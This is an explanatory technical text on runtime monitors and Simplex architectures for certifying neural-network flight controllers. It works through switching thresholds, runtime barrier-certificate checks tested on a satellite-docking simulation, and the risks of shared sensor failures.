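A manufacturer may be able to avoid proving anything about the network. It can add a runtime monitor, a simple program that watches the aircraft and hands control to a simpler, verified controller if necessary. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture. At each control step, the monitor does the following:

1. It estimates the aircraft's state and checks that the sensor readings are recent and consistent.
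2. It checks whether the state lies inside the backup's verified region, with a margin to spare.
3. If so, it passes on the network's command.
4. If not, it switches to the backup, which keeps control.

The margin is necessary because the aircraft keeps moving while the monitor detects the problem and switches. For example, the backup could be the two-neuron controller, with a verified region of |x| ≤ 9. The main controller can be any network, as long as the actuator limits its commands to between −1 and 1. The monitor keeps the main controller active while |x| ≤ r.

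In the worst case, the network pushes x away from zero as hard as it can. Then x⁺ = 1.1x + 1, so x + 10 grows by 10% at each step. If k of these commands take effect between the last state that passed the check and the backup's takeover, x can reach 1.1ᵏ(r + 10) − 10. This must not exceed 9, so

r ≤ 19/1.1ᵏ − 10.

Even an instant monitor has k = 1, because it sees the effect of a command only at the next step.

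In general, let V be the backup's Lyapunov function, with a verified region V(x) ≤ c. Suppose that V can rise by at most G per second in this region, whatever the network and the permitted gusts do, and that detection and switching take τ seconds in total. V then rises by at most Gτ before the backup takes over, so the monitor must switch as soon as

V(x) > c − Gτ.

This rule is easier to compute but stricter. In the example, V(x) = |x| rises by at most 1.9 per step, which gives a threshold of 9 − 1.9k. The table compares the two, with values rounded down:

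| Network commands before takeover, k | Largest safe r | Threshold from the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 5.70 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 4.27 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.97 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.79 | none |
| 6 | 0.72 | none |
| 7 | none | none |

With a delay of seven steps, no threshold is safe, because a faulty network could push the aircraft from perfect trim out of the verified region before the backup took over. Gusts shorten the permitted delay further. For gusts of up to 0.5 and a backup region of |x| ≤ 4, the largest safe threshold r is 2.27 for k = 1 and 0.70 for k = 2, and no threshold is safe for k = 3.

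An unstable aircraft needs a fast monitor. On the X-29, a deviation could double in about 0.12 seconds, so a monitor with that much delay would have to switch before the deviation reached half the recoverable limit, even if the network did nothing harmful in the meantime. With the slow actuator described earlier, fewer states are also recoverable if the network leaves the control surface deflected the wrong way, so a monitor that checked only x could switch too late.

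The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system uses the same principle in service, although it does not supervise a neural network. It takes control from the pilot only when an automatic pull-up would barely clear the terrain.

### What the monitor guarantees

In the example with k = 1, if |x| starts at or below 7.27, it never exceeds 9, even if the network's weights are random. If the backup takes over, the state converges to zero. But the monitor does not intervene if the network keeps |x| below 7.27 without ever settling. This arrangement therefore guarantees that the aircraft stays within limits, but not that it returns to trim.

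A stricter monitor can guarantee convergence by checking each command before it reaches the actuator. It accepts a command u only if |1.1x + u| ≤ 0.99|x|, and otherwise uses the backup's command. The backup's command always passes this test for |x| ≤ 9, so the deviation shrinks by at least 1% per step, however often control switches between the network and the backup. The loop is then asymptotically stable with any network. However, the monitor also rejects useful commands that would briefly increase the deviation.

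In its roadmap, the FAA asks why the second controller should be only a backup if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer is that the network flies better, for instance by using less fuel or following a path more closely. If it doesn't, the backup should fly the aircraft. The FAA also asks whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly and how confident they can be in the backup. These questions matter because the safety proof now depends on those two components instead of the network, and they should be easier to certify.

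The monitor can also check the assumptions behind the backup's proof. Suppose the proof holds for model errors of up to 0.2 per step. The monitor predicts the next state from the current state and command, then compares it with the next reading. If a maintenance error has reversed the control surfaces, the state might go from 1 to 1.7 when the model predicts 0.5. The error of 1.2 exceeds the limit, so the monitor detects immediately that the aircraft doesn't match the model. But switching to the backup would not help, because its commands would also act in reverse. Recovery requires a backup that engineers have verified for that fault.

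Regulators are showing interest in such designs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) assessed runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk, but concluded that safety-critical AI still needs new standards and certification processes. The blog post on EASA's draft describes something similar to a monitor in the Level 3 proposals, an independent system that takes over the role of a watchful human.

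### Checking a certificate during flight

All this assumes engineers have verified the backup's region in advance. When that would take too long, a monitor can instead check just the states the vehicle could reach soon. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for barrier functions. A barrier function B is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. Its rate of change must also satisfy a condition that stops B from going from positive to negative along any trajectory. The set where B(x) ≥ 0 is then forward invariant.

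The monitor needs a model of the vehicle and limits on its commands, but no access to the controller. From the current state, it computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach within a chosen time. If the set contains no unsafe state, the check ends there. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for the boundary where the barrier function B(x) equals zero. Because B is a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces. The monitor checks the barrier condition on one piece, then on its neighbors, which it finds by switching one neuron at a time. If any piece fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

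The proof has to account for the time each check takes. If the monitor takes a reading every ε seconds and must always guarantee the next h seconds, each check has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead. This is because the calculation can take up to ε seconds, and its result stays in use for another ε seconds until the next one is ready. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds if every check finishes within ε seconds.

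They tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite in orbit. The model has six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. They compared the monitor with a tool that checks the whole certificate in advance, using 323 random starting states:

| Certificate network | Full check in advance | Warnings, 4 s lookahead | Warnings, 20 s lookahead | Average time per check, 20 s lookahead |
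|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 4.1 ms |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 8.2 ms |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | unfinished after 2 hours | 5 | 164 | 4.0–7.8 ms |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 | 4.4–8.9 ms |

In the last two rows, the lower time is for runs without a warning and the higher time is for runs with one. At the longest lookahead, the published counts for the eight-layer network add up to only 306 runs, so they may contain an error.

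The monitor found faults in a certificate that the full check could neither prove nor disprove in two hours. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, but the satellite may not be in danger. With a 20-second lookahead, the monitor would have triggered the fail-safe response in 56% of the runs with the 16-layer network. A shorter lookahead gives fewer warnings because the monitor examines fewer states, but it also leaves less time to respond.

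The average times are far below the 0.1-second limit, but the theorem requires every check to finish in time, so a flight version would need a proven maximum check time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that near the boundary, where the monitor may have to examine many pieces, checks could take longer and the fail-safe might react too late.

Long lookaheads would also be difficult on an unstable aircraft. If the monitor in the one-state example uses only the limits on the network's commands, the range of states it must consider from x = 0 grows to ±7.7 after six steps and ±9.5 after seven. With a verified region of |x| ≤ 9, a seven-step lookahead would trigger a warning even at perfect trim. The monitor would need more information about the network's future commands or a shorter lookahead.

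### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network can miss serious sensor failures. If the only sensor sticks at zero, the monitor reads a state of zero, well inside the verified region. The two-neuron network commands zero, the model predicts a next state of zero, and the next reading matches, so every check passes while the real deviation keeps growing.

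Engineers usually answer this objection with redundancy. With three sensors, the monitor can use the middle reading, as the controller did in the earlier example. If the working sensors can be wrong by up to 0.5, the monitor also has to switch at a reading of 6.77 instead of 7.27. Any time the monitor spends confirming a fault before it reacts adds to k.

But identical sensors can fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about three in 100 million. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, such as icing, the chance of losing them together is about one in a million, over 30 times as high. In 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, France, after water froze inside two of its three angle-of-attack sensors and held them at similar values. A monitor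 that followed the majority would have accepted the readings from the two frozen sensors.

A second sensor of a different type gives better protection against failures with a shared cause. Suppose it measures how much x changes in each step, to within 0.05. Since the change equals 0.1x + u, the monitor can subtract the known command u and multiply by 10 to estimate x to within 0.5. If the main sensor is stuck at zero, its reading must differ from the estimate by more than this 0.5 margin once |x| exceeds 1. The backup can then use the model to project the estimate one step forward, with an error of at most 0.55, and keep |x| to about 0.66 or less in the long run.

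This works only in calm air. A gust of 0.5 and a deviation of 5 change x by the same amount in one step, so the second instrument cannot distinguish them. In turbulence, the backup could respond strongly to a deviation that doesn't exist, so the backup's proof has to cover the failed sensor and the gusts together.
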